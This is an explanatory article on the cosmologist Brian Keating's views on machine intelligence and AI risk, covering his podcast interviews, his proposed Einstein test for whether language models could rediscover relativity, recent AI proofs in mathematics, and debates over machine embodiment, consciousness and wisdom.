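# Brian Keating's views on machine intelligence and AI risk

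## Keating, his podcast and his position when ChatGPT appeared

Brian Keating is an American experimental cosmologist and Chancellor's Distinguished Professor of Physics at the University of California, San Diego. He studies the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Since 2018 he has also published a podcast, Into the Impossible, on which he interviews Nobel laureates, philosophers and technologists. By early December 2026 it had reached 651 episodes, and AI had become one of its regular subjects. All five episodes released between 19 November and 1 December 2026 dealt with AI in some way.

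Keating keeps asking whether machines can be intelligent or conscious, whether a program that learned from text can discover a new law of nature, and whether anyone should believe that AI could end humanity. He approaches these questions as a physicist and a heavy user of AI tools. In *Godlike AI Is Here! Peter Diamandis Debates Brian Keating*, a June 2026 debate on Into the Impossible with the entrepreneur and technology optimist, he complained that he was working harder than ever because of AI and said he was addicted to it.

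The best-known event of Keating's scientific career is his team's 2014 announcement of a result from BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole. The team had found a pattern in the polarisation of the microwave background that gravitational waves from the universe's first instant would produce, and a Nobel Prize looked likely. The signal turned out to come largely from dust in our own galaxy, which also emits polarised light. He has written on Into the Impossible that the disappointment led him to write his memoir, *Losing the Nobel Prize*, which he describes as a reflection on what physics is and on its blurry border with metaphysics.

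Within a few lines, Keating mentions both BICEP2 and his wish to test whether AI can produce breakthroughs in physics, but he connects BICEP2 only to the book. Between the two, he quotes the psychologist Adam Grant's advice not to believe everything he can prove and not to automatically dismiss whatever he cannot falsify. Being fooled by dust could make someone more demanding about evidence, or more tolerant of ideas that nobody can yet test. Unless Keating himself says that the dust changed how he judges claims about AI, tracing his doubts about AI to BICEP2 is a guess about his psychology.

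### Five terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI put online in November 2022, is built on one. In *What does ChatGPT really know about physics?*, Perkowitz (2023) explained to physicists that the program responds to a prompt by picking the words most likely to follow and building sentences out of them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most mental tasks, but speakers set very different thresholds for it. Ira Flatow, the host of the American radio programme Science Friday, described it as outperforming humans on any task. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can ever control a machine much smarter than people, told Keating in 2026 that a weak form of AGI already exists (Into the Impossible, *Roman Yampolskiy*). Keating's own test is whether a machine could have the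 kind of insight that led Einstein to general relativity, a standard most people would not meet.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms all humans in every domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularise the word, defines it slightly less strictly, as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Yampolskiy told Keating that his own P(doom) is near 1 and that Yann LeCun's is near 0. LeCun is a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of neural networks.

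### Which words are Keating's own

Interviewers have to voice opinions they do not hold, and Keating does so constantly. Anyone who quotes his questions as his beliefs can attribute almost any view about AI to him.

The clearest example is Keating's conversation with Yampolskiy, whose thesis is that controlling a superintelligence is provably impossible. Keating answers with an argument he attributes to the physicist David Deutsch. On this view, humans are "universal explainers", meaning that no knowledge is permanently out of their reach. Someone could therefore explain an AI, so controlling one cannot be impossible in principle. While making the argument, Keating tells Yampolskiy that he is playing devil's advocate and says, "I'm not saying this is my position".

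Later in the same Into the Impossible episode, Keating brings up Deutsch again, in looser terms. If humans are universal explainers, he says, "that means to me there's no insoluble problems", and he includes the control of superintelligence among the soluble ones. He is restating Deutsch's position here, although the line quoted alone could be mistaken for his own belief. He then asks Yampolskiy where Deutsch went wrong. Because Keating is playing devil's advocate, the episode doesn't show whether he thinks superintelligence can be controlled.

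Keating spends several minutes explaining the theory of Roger Penrose, the Nobel laureate who holds that no computer can reproduce human understanding, and asks Yampolskiy for the best case in its favour. He then says, "I don't believe he's right, by the way." That direct statement is stronger evidence of Keating's own view than his long paraphrase of Penrose.

Keating's challenges to guests are harder to classify, because a host may raise objections he doesn't hold. "Let me push back with respect," he tells Yampolskiy, then worries that the field has settled on language models running on graphics chips because they came first, whether or not they are the best route to new physics. He probably means it, since he calls the problem a "fatal flaw, in my opinion" and also raised it with Diamandis, an optimist who expects AI to solve mathematics and physics within about five years. A host who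 only wanted to provoke would tend to pick a different objection for an optimist than for a pessimist like Yampolskiy.

Recordings in which someone else interviews Keating are even better evidence of his views, because he has to answer questions. In *What If Einstein Had ChatGPT?*, a November 2026 episode of Into the Impossible, Hans Busstra of the Essentia Foundation interviews him.

Episode titles and introductions are the least reliable evidence of Keating's views. In *Godlike AI Is Here!*, he offers Diamandis his "current pitch for why I don't think we're at AGI". The title advertises the episode but contradicts what Keating says in it. His spoken introductions are also promotional. He opens the Yampolskiy episode by announcing that a founder of AI safety "just told me we're building something we can never switch off". A highlights box on the transcript page puts the second half of that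 sentence under Keating's name and omits "just told me", which makes Yampolskiy's opinion look like Keating's own.

Both transcripts are automatic, and some of their errors could mislead readers. "PDUM" is easy to recognise as p(doom), but other errors are harder to spot. In the Diamandis debate, the software splits one of Keating's questions, putting "is scale alone" under his name and "sufficient" at the start of Diamandis's reply. When Keating describes Einstein's achievement to Yampolskiy, the transcript reads "No space time is curved". He almost certainly said "No, spacetime is curved", which is the central idea of general relativity, but the missing comma reverses the meaning. Any surprising line needs checking against the sentences around it, and ideally against the audio.

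### What he thought in 2022 and 2023

Keating was asking about machine minds around the time ChatGPT appeared, and probably before. Episode 256 of his show, *Nick Bostrom: Superintelligence*, introduced listeners to Bostrom's view that superintelligence could be highly dangerous but that people are not powerless to prevent the harm. Keating later re-released what seems to be the same conversation as the Into the Impossible episode *Are We Living in a Simulation?*, dating it to 2022 in his description. The month is uncertain, so the conversation may have come before or after ChatGPT's release that November.

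The chapter list of the re-released Into the Impossible episode is a fair guide to what interested Keating. Within six minutes he and Bostrom are discussing how an AI could have emotions and be creative, and three minutes later how a computing device could feel pain. They then discuss the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in written conversation, and only after twenty minutes reach the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our world is itself a computer program. A chapter near the end is about whether computers are "really getting 'smarter'", and the quotation marks around the last word suggest some doubt. No chapter heading mentions extinction. The headings do not show which answers Keating favoured.

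Keating at some point told Bostrom his objection to a famous argument for AI risk, the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make paperclips, converts everything it can reach into paperclips. As Keating recalled the exchange to Yampolskiy in 2026, he said the scenario would be fine on an infinite planet, but ours has a limited stock of iron, nickel and cobalt. He may not have raised this objection by 2022. Bostrom returned to *Into the Impossible* to discuss a later book, *Deep Utopia*, and Keating brought up that book just before the paperclips, so the objection may well come from the second conversation.

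*Noam Chomsky on AI, Neural Networks, and the Future of Linguistics*, which Keating published on 20 September 2023, is almost certainly an old interview under a new title, recorded more than two years before ChatGPT's release. The episode notes give Chomsky's age as 91, but he was 94 when it was published, and one chapter concerns the backlash to an open letter that appeared in *Harper's Magazine* in July 2020. The interview therefore shouldn't be read as a response to ChatGPT. Keating's interview with Stephen Wolfram about whether AI will end mathematics doesn't show his views in the months after the release either, since it came out in December 2026.

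Keating also interviewed Peter Diamandis in this period, apparently in November 2023. He released the interview on Into the Impossible as *Peter Diamandis*, with the subtitle *Are We Moving Too Fast With AI?!* The subtitle was meant to attract an audience and doesn't show that Keating was alarmed.

The best remaining candidate for a baseline is Moonshots' *The Realistic Future of AI w/ Brian Keating* (2023), an episode of Diamandis's podcast dated 8 June 2023, when ChatGPT was about six months old. Keating was the guest, and the conversation lasted an hour and three quarters. The most detailed account of what he said is a machine-made summary, Moonshots' *The Realistic Future of AI With Brian Keating*, and some parts of it are much more reliable than others.

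According to the summary, Keating used Einstein's "happiest thought", the 1907 insight that a falling person feels no gravity, to ask whether a machine without a body could make such a discovery. This item has good support because Keating, debating Diamandis in June 2026, recalled making that argument on Moonshots "a couple years ago". So by mid-2023 he was already making the argument he is now best known for on this subject.

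A second item is plausible. Keating reportedly asked for a "Drake equation for AGI", with error bars. The original equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down in 1961, estimates the number N of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we could detect:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The factors in the Drake equation range from the rate of star formation (R*) to how long a civilisation transmits (L). The request sounds like Keating, because he and Bostrom had already discussed a Drake equation for the simulation hypothesis. According to the summary, forecasts of catastrophe and utopia are equally unfounded until they have error bars.

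Suppose that an estimate of AI catastrophe also had seven factors, each uncertain by ten times in either direction, with independent errors. On a logarithmic scale, the errors would combine to √7, or about 2.6, powers of ten, which is a factor of roughly 440 each way. A central estimate of one in a thousand would then be compatible with anything from about two in a million to 44 percent. That range is an equally good reason to distrust a confident p(doom) and a confident dismissal of the risk. The summary includes no factors for the AI version, so in June 2023 the idea was still only a demand for a calculation.

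The evidence for the remaining items is weaker. According to the summary, Keating doubts that AGI will bring catastrophe and calls his own position "AI minimalism". His recorded words confirm neither the doubt nor the label, and the label should not be quoted as his. The summary also includes a ranking of dangers that treats lost jobs and malicious users as real and a *Terminator* scenario as highly improbable, but it does not make clear which of the two men proposed it.

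According to the same summary, both men agreed that greater intelligence goes with greater compassion. If Keating did hold that view in 2023, it would explain a relaxed attitude to superintelligence better than any demand for error bars, since he would expect a smarter machine to be kinder. The obvious objection is that humans are far more intelligent than gorillas, and that has not kept gorillas safe. Keating had already printed Bostrom's standard version of this comparison in the notes to episode 256, including Bostrom's point that the survival of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

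## Whether language models can discover new physics

By mid-2023, Keating was already making his argument about Einstein's happiest thought, and he has since developed it into a proposed experiment. A researcher would train a language model only on physics from before Einstein's breakthrough and see whether it discovers relativity. Keating calls this the Einstein test or, half-joking, the Keating-Hassabis-Einstein test, after himself and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He thinks current models would fail it.

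### The physics in the test

In a vacuum, a hammer and a feather fall together. In Newton's mechanics this looks like a coincidence. A body's resistance to being pushed is its inertial mass, mᵢ, and its response to gravity is its gravitational mass, m_g. For a falling body

mᵢ a = m_g g

so every body has the same acceleration a only if the two masses are always equal, and Newton's theory gives no reason why they should be. Experimenters had nonetheless confirmed the equality to about one part in a billion, as Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, recounts.

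Einstein took the coincidence as a clue. If everything in a falling lift falls together, a passenger floats, and no experiment inside a small lift can reveal a gravitational field. Conversely, a passenger in a rocket accelerating through empty space feels pressed to the floor, just as on Earth. This equivalence principle implies that gravity bends light, because a light ray crossing the accelerating rocket curves relative to the cabin. Over the next eight years Einstein developed the idea into general relativity, in which mass curves spacetime and freely falling bodies follow the straightest possible paths through it.

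Mercury provided an early check. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun, the perihelion, moves round by about 575 arcseconds a century relative to the stars (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported an unexplained excess in 1859, and others went looking for a hidden planet, which they called Vulcan. General relativity needs no extra planet. It predicts that the perihelion advances on each orbit by

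Δφ = 6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

where G is Newton's constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the orbit's long axis and e its eccentricity. For Mercury, GM/c² is 1.477 km, a is 57.9 million km and e is 0.206, so Δφ is 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415.2 orbits in a century, and 415.2 × 0.1035 gives 43.0 arcseconds, the missing amount. (Keating told Yampolskiy on Into the Impossible that the figure was 42 and that astronomers had known of it since the 1700s. Neither slip affects his argument.)

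### How the test would work

The experimenter first picks a date and removes all later text from the training data. Keating has given different dates. He used 1907 with Yampolskiy, and both 1907 and 1911 with Diamandis. In *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, a 2026 debate on Into the Impossible with the entrepreneur who released the image generator Stable Diffusion, he said 1905 or 1911. A chapter heading in the Busstra episode refers to "pre-1900 data".

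A model trained only on text up to 1900 would first have to find special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time without gravity. A model with a 1911 cutoff could already have Einstein's "happiest thought" in its training data, because he set out the equivalence principle in a 1907 review article. The 1911 version can test whether a model gets from that principle to general relativity, but not whether it could have the thought itself. For Keating's purpose, the cutoff has to fall in 1907, before that article.

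Keating would then give the model data on Mercury's orbit as evidence. But in 1907 Einstein had the idea that led to general relativity, and he did not explain Mercury's orbit until 1915. The writer Ian Leslie argues in his newsletter, The Ruffian, that planetary data would have given a 1907 model "barely a squeak of an error signal".

Success also needs a definition, and Keating has offered several. He has at various times asked for a prediction of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, for the equivalence principle, for Einstein's equations and, in a 2025 conversation with the mathematician Terence Tao, for any unknown prediction that people can verify. A model could meet the first standard without meeting the other three.

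Leaked knowledge would spoil any version of the test, since a model that has read about relativity may only be reproducing what it read. Keating complained to Diamandis on Into the Impossible that even a middling model has absorbed some notion of relativity from *Spider-Man: Into the Spider-Verse*. Less obvious leaks are a concern for both derivative and careful projects. They include a modern preface in a scanned old book, a wrong date in a library catalogue, and a prompt that hints at the answer by asking about geometry.

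An examiner who hands over Mercury's orbit and nothing else has already hinted at where Newton fails.

The idea predates its name. In *Algorithmic Genius Inferencer*, Lynch (2024), a private correspondent promoting his own theory of the universe, quotes Keating asking in a video for "another Turing test", in which AGI would mean "coming up with new laws of physics". Lynch's email dates from 25 February 2024, so the video is at least that old. Hassabis publicly proposed his version in February 2026. He would freeze a model's knowledge before 1905, supply the puzzling experiments of the time and see whether it invents special relativity. Others had described such a test in 2025.

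Keating told Diamandis he would like to think Hassabis had read "my paper", written two years earlier. Keating gave no title or journal, and he offered to send Yampolskiy a "paper draft" on the same idea. The paper appears to be an unpublished manuscript, and there is no evidence that Hassabis saw it.

### Attempts so far

Keating has described his own tests several times, and the accounts differ. In the *Terry Tao* episode of Into the Impossible, he says that he and his student Evan Watson gave a model 3,000 years of data on Mercury's orbit. They asked it to notice the anomaly and then predict it, and it was "completely unable". He adds that they "had to first discretize everything" (break it into separate points) and make the geometry flat. Talking to Yampolskiy, he describes a custom-trained model that was supposed to reproduce the Riemann tensor, the standard mathematical measure of curvature,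 and arrive at Einstein's equations. In this version, the model itself put spacetime on a four-dimensional grid.

It matters who chose the grid, because if Keating and Watson imposed a flat one, they ruled out the right answer before the model started. Using a grid doesn't by itself rule out that answer, since physicists who simulate colliding black holes use grids that carry curvature. In these accounts Keating doesn't give the model's size, its training text, the prompts, the number of attempts or the scoring.

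The Mercury result is also odd because an ordinary 2025 model has been trained on many explanations of Mercury's precession, and that leaked knowledge should have helped it. If it failed anyway, it may have been because it couldn't process a long table of positions, which has little to do with having a happy thought like Einstein's. Such a table also isn't historical evidence, because nobody measured Mercury precisely 3,000 years ago. Astronomers compute the early positions using equations that already include general relativity.

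The independent researcher Michael Hla has run a better-described experiment. According to AI Productivity, a site about AI tools, he trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on about 22 billion tokens, or word fragments, of pre-1900 text. He filtered out later physics, trained the model further on some 2,600 old physics texts, and then used about 53,000 examples to train it to answer questions. When the model was given the experiments that led to quantum theory, its output at one point included the conclusion that light comes in separate pieces. It also produced explanations of particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

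Hla's experiment shows why a model's failure on this test is hard to interpret. His corpus is tiny by current standards, and the supply of old text is limited. A model that fails may be unable to discover anything, or it may just have been trained on too little text to reason well.

Mostaque told Keating that a very small model, trained on data up to 1911, had reached Einstein's field equations without the equivalence principle. He said the model started from special relativity in the geometric form that Hermann Minkowski gave it in 1908. It then let η, the table of numbers that defines distances in flat spacetime, vary from place to place, and worked through the mathematics. Mostaque said he hadn't yet fully checked the training data for later physics and expected to release a paper within weeks.

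The derivation is plausible as mathematics. Once distances can vary from point to point, a few requirements of simplicity and consistency leave very few possible equations, and David Hilbert took a similar approach in 1915. But somebody still has to say that the varying distances are gravity and that they affect all matter alike, which reintroduces the equivalence principle. If the data prove clean, Mostaque's model will have shown that a machine could do the derivation, and the harder question will be who supplied the physical interpretation.

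### Prediction and Einstein's jump

Yampolskiy disagrees with Keating that a text predictor is the wrong tool for discovering new physics. He argues that science comes down to predicting the next bit in a string of data and preferring the simplest formula that does so, and that language models are exceptionally good at this. Keating replies that "science is not a language, it has language in it".

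Mercury is a good case for deciding between them. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens as 1/r^(2+δ) instead of 1/r². A planet's perihelion would then advance by about πδ radians on each orbit, and δ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ would give Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds per century. Hall's fix adds only one number and predicts Mercury's orbit well. The Moon's motion later ruled it out, but a system trained only to predict Mercury's orbit would have gained nothing by looking further. General relativity is the better summary of everything physicists have measured since, and they made many of those measurements because they already had the theory.

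Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws a general argument from this. Following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, he distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule, as when an astronomer computes an orbit from Newton's law. Induction extracts a rule from many cases. Abduction invents an explanation for a surprising fact, such as Vulcan or curved spacetime. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He grants that a model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions, but he calls models "structurally incapable" of the jump to those assumptions.

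Keating read from this paper to Yampolskiy and Mostaque and interpreted it as meaning that "there's some magic in the machine". Zahavy doesn't claim this. He proposes giving AI systems physically consistent simulations of the world as a remedy, so his objection applies to models that learn from text and doesn't rule out success by other machines. His evidence is also a single historical case, which shows that induction from the available data probably wouldn't have produced relativity but doesn't establish what a neural network can never do. Yampolskiy replied that aeroplanes fly without copying birds, and that AI may reach equally great inventions by another route.

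A result from early 2026 is a borderline case. As Anthropic (2026) describes it, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified a set of physics expressions, spotted a pattern in the small cases and conjectured a formula for all of them. Another version of the model proved it after about 12 hours. The conjecture was new to the human authors, but they had chosen the problem and built the framework. In Peirce's terms, this is closer to induction than to an abductive jump.

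### Lock-in and training data

Keating worries that the field has locked itself into language models and graphics chips because they came first. He compares this to the QWERTY keyboard, which survived although the Dvorak layout was, he says, much more efficient. He points out that engineers designed graphics chips for video games like *Doom*, and that the chips happened to suit language models. That combination now attracts trillions of dollars, while most new models introduce little new mathematics. He doubts that such a design will ever produce new laws of nature.

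The keyboard example is weaker than it sounds. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was poor. Yampolskiy replied that the hardware is universal, meaning it can run any computation, and that the field can move to quantum or optical machines if it needs to. Keating accepted that the hardware is universal but asked whether that was enough. He was right to ask, because a machine that can in principle run every program may still never find the useful one.

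Diamandis raised a better objection when he wondered whether language models could help discover the next architecture, since a keyboard can't design its replacement. Even if all of Keating's premises hold, they show only that a better design may exist, not that the current one can't make discoveries.

His other argument is that models learn from what people have written, so their errors and abilities are, as he told Tao, "bounded by the amount of human knowledge" in the training set. New human material arrives slowly. Keating jokes about waiting for the next *Fast and Furious* film, and he asked Yampolskiy whether the field was waiting for *Grand Theft Auto 6* so that a model could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He found that hard to believe. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026.

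Yampolskiy had already explained how that could happen. Go programs improved by playing themselves, without human games. In mathematics, each theorem a system proves becomes new training material, and simulations and experiments can supply more. He would like to see someone train a model only on natural data, such as prime numbers and DNA, with no human text.

Self-generated data has to be checked for correctness, though. The rules of Go provide a check, and so does proof-checking software. A new law of physics has to be tested by experiment, which may take decades, and cosmologists have only one universe to observe. Keating's argument therefore holds up much better for his own field than for mathematics. He also recalls a stronger version from his interview with LeCun, who told him that AI hadn't reached the level of a cat and stressed how much data the senses take in. Data from cameras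 and robots might close that gap, but more films wouldn't.

### What Tao said about Fermat

Keating's favourite evidence in 2026 was a remark he attributed to Tao. He told Diamandis he had asked Tao whether AI could reproduce Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2), and that "he said, no". Keating made much the same point to Yampolskiy and in the Mostaque debate.

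Tao's recorded answer differs from Keating's account. When Keating asked him on Into the Impossible, Tao replied, "It can, but often because of what's called contamination." He explained that models had read the textbooks and might be repeating them, like a student who has memorised a proof. Keating may be remembering another exchange, but his retellings don't agree with each other either. He told Diamandis that Tao considered AI very good at checking proofs, but told Yampolskiy that AI couldn't even verify this one.

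Tao's actual answer would have supported Keating's argument better. It raises the same worry about leaked knowledge that motivates the Einstein test. Wiles's proof is a poor measure of originality because a model that reproduces it may only be repeating what it was trained on.

The claim no longer holds. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. The run began on 7 August 2026 and took about eleven days. The proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

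Claude followed the argument of Wiles and Richard Taylor rather than finding a new route, and it built on existing Lean libraries and a plan from Imperial College London. This is exactly what Keating had said AI couldn't do, but it doesn't answer the question he cares about most.

### Granting mathematics, holding out on physics

By the autumn of 2026, scepticism about AI in mathematics was hard to defend. In late October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Keating recorded an interview with the Fields medallist Alessio Figalli two days later. The proof concerns physics but doesn't add a law of nature, since physicists wrote the theory down in the 1950s and have used it for decades. It makes part of the theory mathematically rigorous but leaves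 open the "mass gap", the question of why the theory's lightest particle has mass.

A result in physics itself is harder for Keating to dismiss. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports on TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 research calculations that the theorist Suvrat Raju organised. To avoid leakage, Raju asked physicists for unpublished results, each about a day's work for a leading expert. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially seemed to get nearly 90 percent right. When the organisers showed it the human solutions to the rest, it found errors in them, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50, at under $3 an answer.

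AI can do physics if physics means well-defined calculation, and it can do more than repeat answers that people have already written down. Raju plans no second version because harder questions would be open research problems with no known answers. Kagan-Kans adds that physics depends on experiment and that its deepest questions are too open for anyone to know how quickly AI can help.

That is roughly where Keating now seems to stand, although the evidence is mostly show notes. The Into the Impossible notes for the Busstra episode of 28 November include the question of whether AI can "do math but never discover fundamentally new physics". According to one chapter heading, AI "cannot solve the biggest crisis in cosmology". The Figalli episode includes a chapter on whether AI can have Einstein's happy thought. In the notes to his Wolfram interview, released on 1 December, Keating compares AI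 with Mathematica, the software that made calculation possible at the push of a button in 1988, and writes that mathematics survived it. The Busstra episode deserves the most weight, since Keating was the guest.

His recorded words suggest a slightly different distinction, between solving a problem and inventing one, which applies in mathematics as well as physics. Talking to Yampolskiy earlier in 2026, he accepted that AI was solving the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős one after another, and that no human would beat a computer at chess again. He said this interested him less than the invention of chess or Go. In his February 2024 remark, he made new physics the standard for AGI but did not contrast it with mathematics.

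Keating mentioned in passing to Yampolskiy what may be the most useful version of the Einstein test, which is to ask a model what dark matter is. Astronomers explained Uranus's departure from its predicted path by finding an unseen planet, Neptune, but they needed a new theory of gravity to explain Mercury's. Galaxies move as though they contain more mass than anyone can see, and the cause could again be hidden matter or a wrong law. Nobody knows the answer, so it can't be in the model's training data, but nobody could grade the model's reply until new observations came in.

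## Whether machines can feel, be conscious or be wise

Another reason Keating doubts that a language model could do what Einstein did is that a model has no body, which would remain a limitation even if its training data were perfect. As Keating tells it, Einstein's idea that a falling person feels no gravity began with the lurch in the stomach that people get on a roller coaster.

His questions then extend to bodily sensation, conscious experience, wisdom and moral standing. A machine could have one of these without another. For example, a robot could register a fall without experiencing anything, and a program could give wise advice without deserving protection. Keating asserts that today's models lack bodily sensation and wisdom. He mostly asks questions about consciousness, and he told Diamandis on Into the Impossible that he doesn't know whether AIs can feel joy. He has asked Yampolskiy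 and Mostaque what people owe to AI systems, without giving his own answer.

Keating is bluntest when someone else is interviewing him. The British podcaster Peter McCormack does so in *The Universe Didn’t Come From Nothing*, a 2026 recording from Into the Impossible. Keating tells him, "AI is a tool. It is not a human." He then asks what the happiest day of a language model's life might be, and dismisses the question as nonsensical.

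### The happiest-thought argument

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Einstein's insight drew on the felt sensation of falling.
2. Current models have no such sensation.
3. Nothing can reach an insight of this kind without the sensation.
4. So current models can't reach such insights.

Keating rarely says that the sensation is necessary, and he often phrases his conclusion as a question. But his argument fails if the sensation merely helped.

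The history gives him less support than he suggests. Einstein recalled in a 1922 lecture that the idea struck him while he was sitting in a chair at the Bern patent office, imagining a fall. Memories of real falls may have helped, but Keating himself says that even a four-year-old can have the experience, so it can't be what set Einstein apart. Physicists had also had it throughout the 220 years between Newton's *Principia* and 1907. Einstein's new step was to suppose that the equivalence held for all of physics, including light, which nobody can feel by falling.

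It is also unclear what Keating thinks current models lack. He asked McCormack whether anyone would drop an NVIDIA computer off a tower to show it how falling feels. Some laptops of the 2000s could detect a fall because their accelerometers read roughly zero in free fall, and they parked their hard disks before hitting the floor. If Keating means that models can't sense falling, they lack hardware. If he means that falling has to feel like something, his argument is about consciousness, and a robot full of sensors might still lack that feeling.

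Keating's own remarks support both sides. When he put the question to Yampolskiy and Mostaque on Into the Impossible, he conceded that the lack of a body may limit machines "maybe only currently", and he told Diamandis that robots will have sensors. But he told McCormack that Einstein's insight was "an intrinsically humanistic thing", which sensors would not give a machine.

Yampolskiy replied that models already show something like excitement. Some models write out their reasoning in English before they answer. He told Keating on Into the Impossible that, just before solving an Erdős problem, one model wrote about having a crazy idea. I would hesitate to take that as a sign of feeling, because the human writing that models are trained on includes many people exclaiming over breakthroughs.

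The remark may still have been useful if it marked the idea as worth pursuing, which is part of what excitement does for people. And Einstein's joy came after his thought, so a machine without joy might have the same thought.

Other guests have argued that simulation can replace a body. In *AI Has Free Will?*, an Into the Impossible episode recorded in June 2025, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder pointed out that engineers already train robots to climb stairs in virtual worlds, where a supercomputer can fit vast amounts of practice into a few days. She thought an AI could eventually reach human-level insight without direct contact with the physical world, but expected robots to reach it much sooner. Mostaque compared a model to a brain in a vat, which could still dream and visualise.

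A simulator contains only the physics its programmers put in. An agent falling inside a Newtonian simulator would see nearby objects float alongside it, and could learn everything a person can learn from the roller coaster. It couldn't find out whether light follows the same rule unless the programmers already knew. Einstein couldn't check that in 1907 either, so the agent would be no worse off than he was.

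Mostaque's reported derivation of Einstein's equations without the equivalence principle challenges the argument more directly. If the derivation is correct, the sensation isn't necessary for reaching the equations, though it may still contribute to understanding them. In support of the argument, Keating says Noam Chomsky told him that models can't have such intuitions because they lack the sensations.

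Keating's argument is a fair reason to expect that a machine would find such ideas in a different way, but it gives little reason to think that a machine could not find them.

### Penrose, free will and mortality

Penrose's claim that no computer can reproduce human understanding is much stronger, and he argues for it from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent set of formal rules that can handle basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable, yet a mathematician who trusts the rules can see that the statement is true. Penrose concludes that the mathematician isn't following such rules. The usual objection is that seeing this truth requires knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows whether the rules a brain might follow are consistent.

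Penrose also needs some physics that a computer can't imitate. He proposes that a quantum superposition, in which matter is in two arrangements at once, collapses by itself after a time of roughly

τ ≈ ħ / E_G

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E_G is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he places these collapses in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Yampolskiy answered Keating with a paper by the physicist Max Tegmark, who calculated in 2000 that such superpositions in a warm brain would fall apart within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute the calculation.

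When Keating presented Penrose's theory on Into the Impossible, he added that no such collapse happens in a graphics chip. But he rejected the theory for lack of evidence, then asked whether biological hardware might still differ from silicon in some way. Without the theory, he has no explanation for why it would. If a brain's work is computable, a computer could in principle also supply the signals the body sends to the brain, so "maybe only currently" is the natural position for him to hold.

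Keating has not stated a position on free will, but he has a favourite puzzle about it. He told Hossenfelder that Sam Harris, Daniel Dennett and Robert Sapolsky had all told him free will doesn't exist, yet none of them had met anyone who acts as if they lack it. Dennett actually defended a version of free will compatible with determinism. The puzzle is a weak objection to determinism, because weighing options can be one of the causes that determine what a person does.

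The line "free will doesn't exist", printed under Keating's name on the Into the Impossible transcript page, is his summary of Hossenfelder's view. In his introduction, he also promises that she will explain why AI may already have the same kind of agency as people. She says that neither has free will in the strict sense, but that if the term means acting on internal deliberation, current AI has "a very, very low level" of it. She also suggested that happiness is a reward signal and that AI therefore already has the root of it, while Keating only joked about robots needing "robotamine".

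Keating told McCormack that people are the only creatures that know they will die, and so the only ones that know how precious life is. He takes this from *The Denial of Death*, in which the anthropologist Ernest Becker argues that people do almost everything, from building pyramids to seeking mates, to hold off the knowledge of death. Keating applies it to Einstein, who could have spent his limited time with his children but couldn't stop working. This may explain a person's motive for spending eight years on general relativity, but a machine doesn't need a motive to keep working on a problem somebody else has set it.

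### Wisdom and work

Diamandis thinks AI is about to produce wisdom "in spades". He uses "wisdom" to mean choosing well among possibilities. He told Keating on Into the Impossible that people used to consult village elders because the elders had seen so many situations play out. He said an advanced AI could simulate a hundred billion scenarios and pick the one with the best outcome.

Keating disagreed, at least about AI "at their current level". He accepted that AIs already run such simulations, but he defined wisdom as a combination of experience, judgment and learning from mistakes. He said it was hard to see how a machine learns from its own mistakes.

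That is the weakest part of his definition, since training a neural network means measuring its errors and adjusting it to reduce them. He also cited a pilots' saying that life is too short to make every mistake yourself, so pilots have to study the mistakes of others. A model trained on accident reports does much of this. Keating later named Shakespeare, Epictetus, Jesus and the Torah as sources of his own wisdom, all of which appear in the training data of language models.

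Keating has a case about judgment. A simulation can estimate how likely each outcome is, but somebody has to decide what makes an outcome good before a machine can rank the outcomes. Diamandis's phrase "best outcome" assumes that decision has already been made. His village elders were useful partly because they could tell a young man that he wanted the wrong thing.

Keating uses himself as an example of a failure of wisdom. If someone had offered him 150 of the world's greatest graduate students, available around the clock, he would have expected to be on a beach, but he works more than he ever has. He told Diamandis he didn't feel he was getting any benefit, but that he loved it and was addicted. He told Yampolskiy that he spends a lot of time setting up AI agents, then uses them once and moves on to "the next shiny toy".

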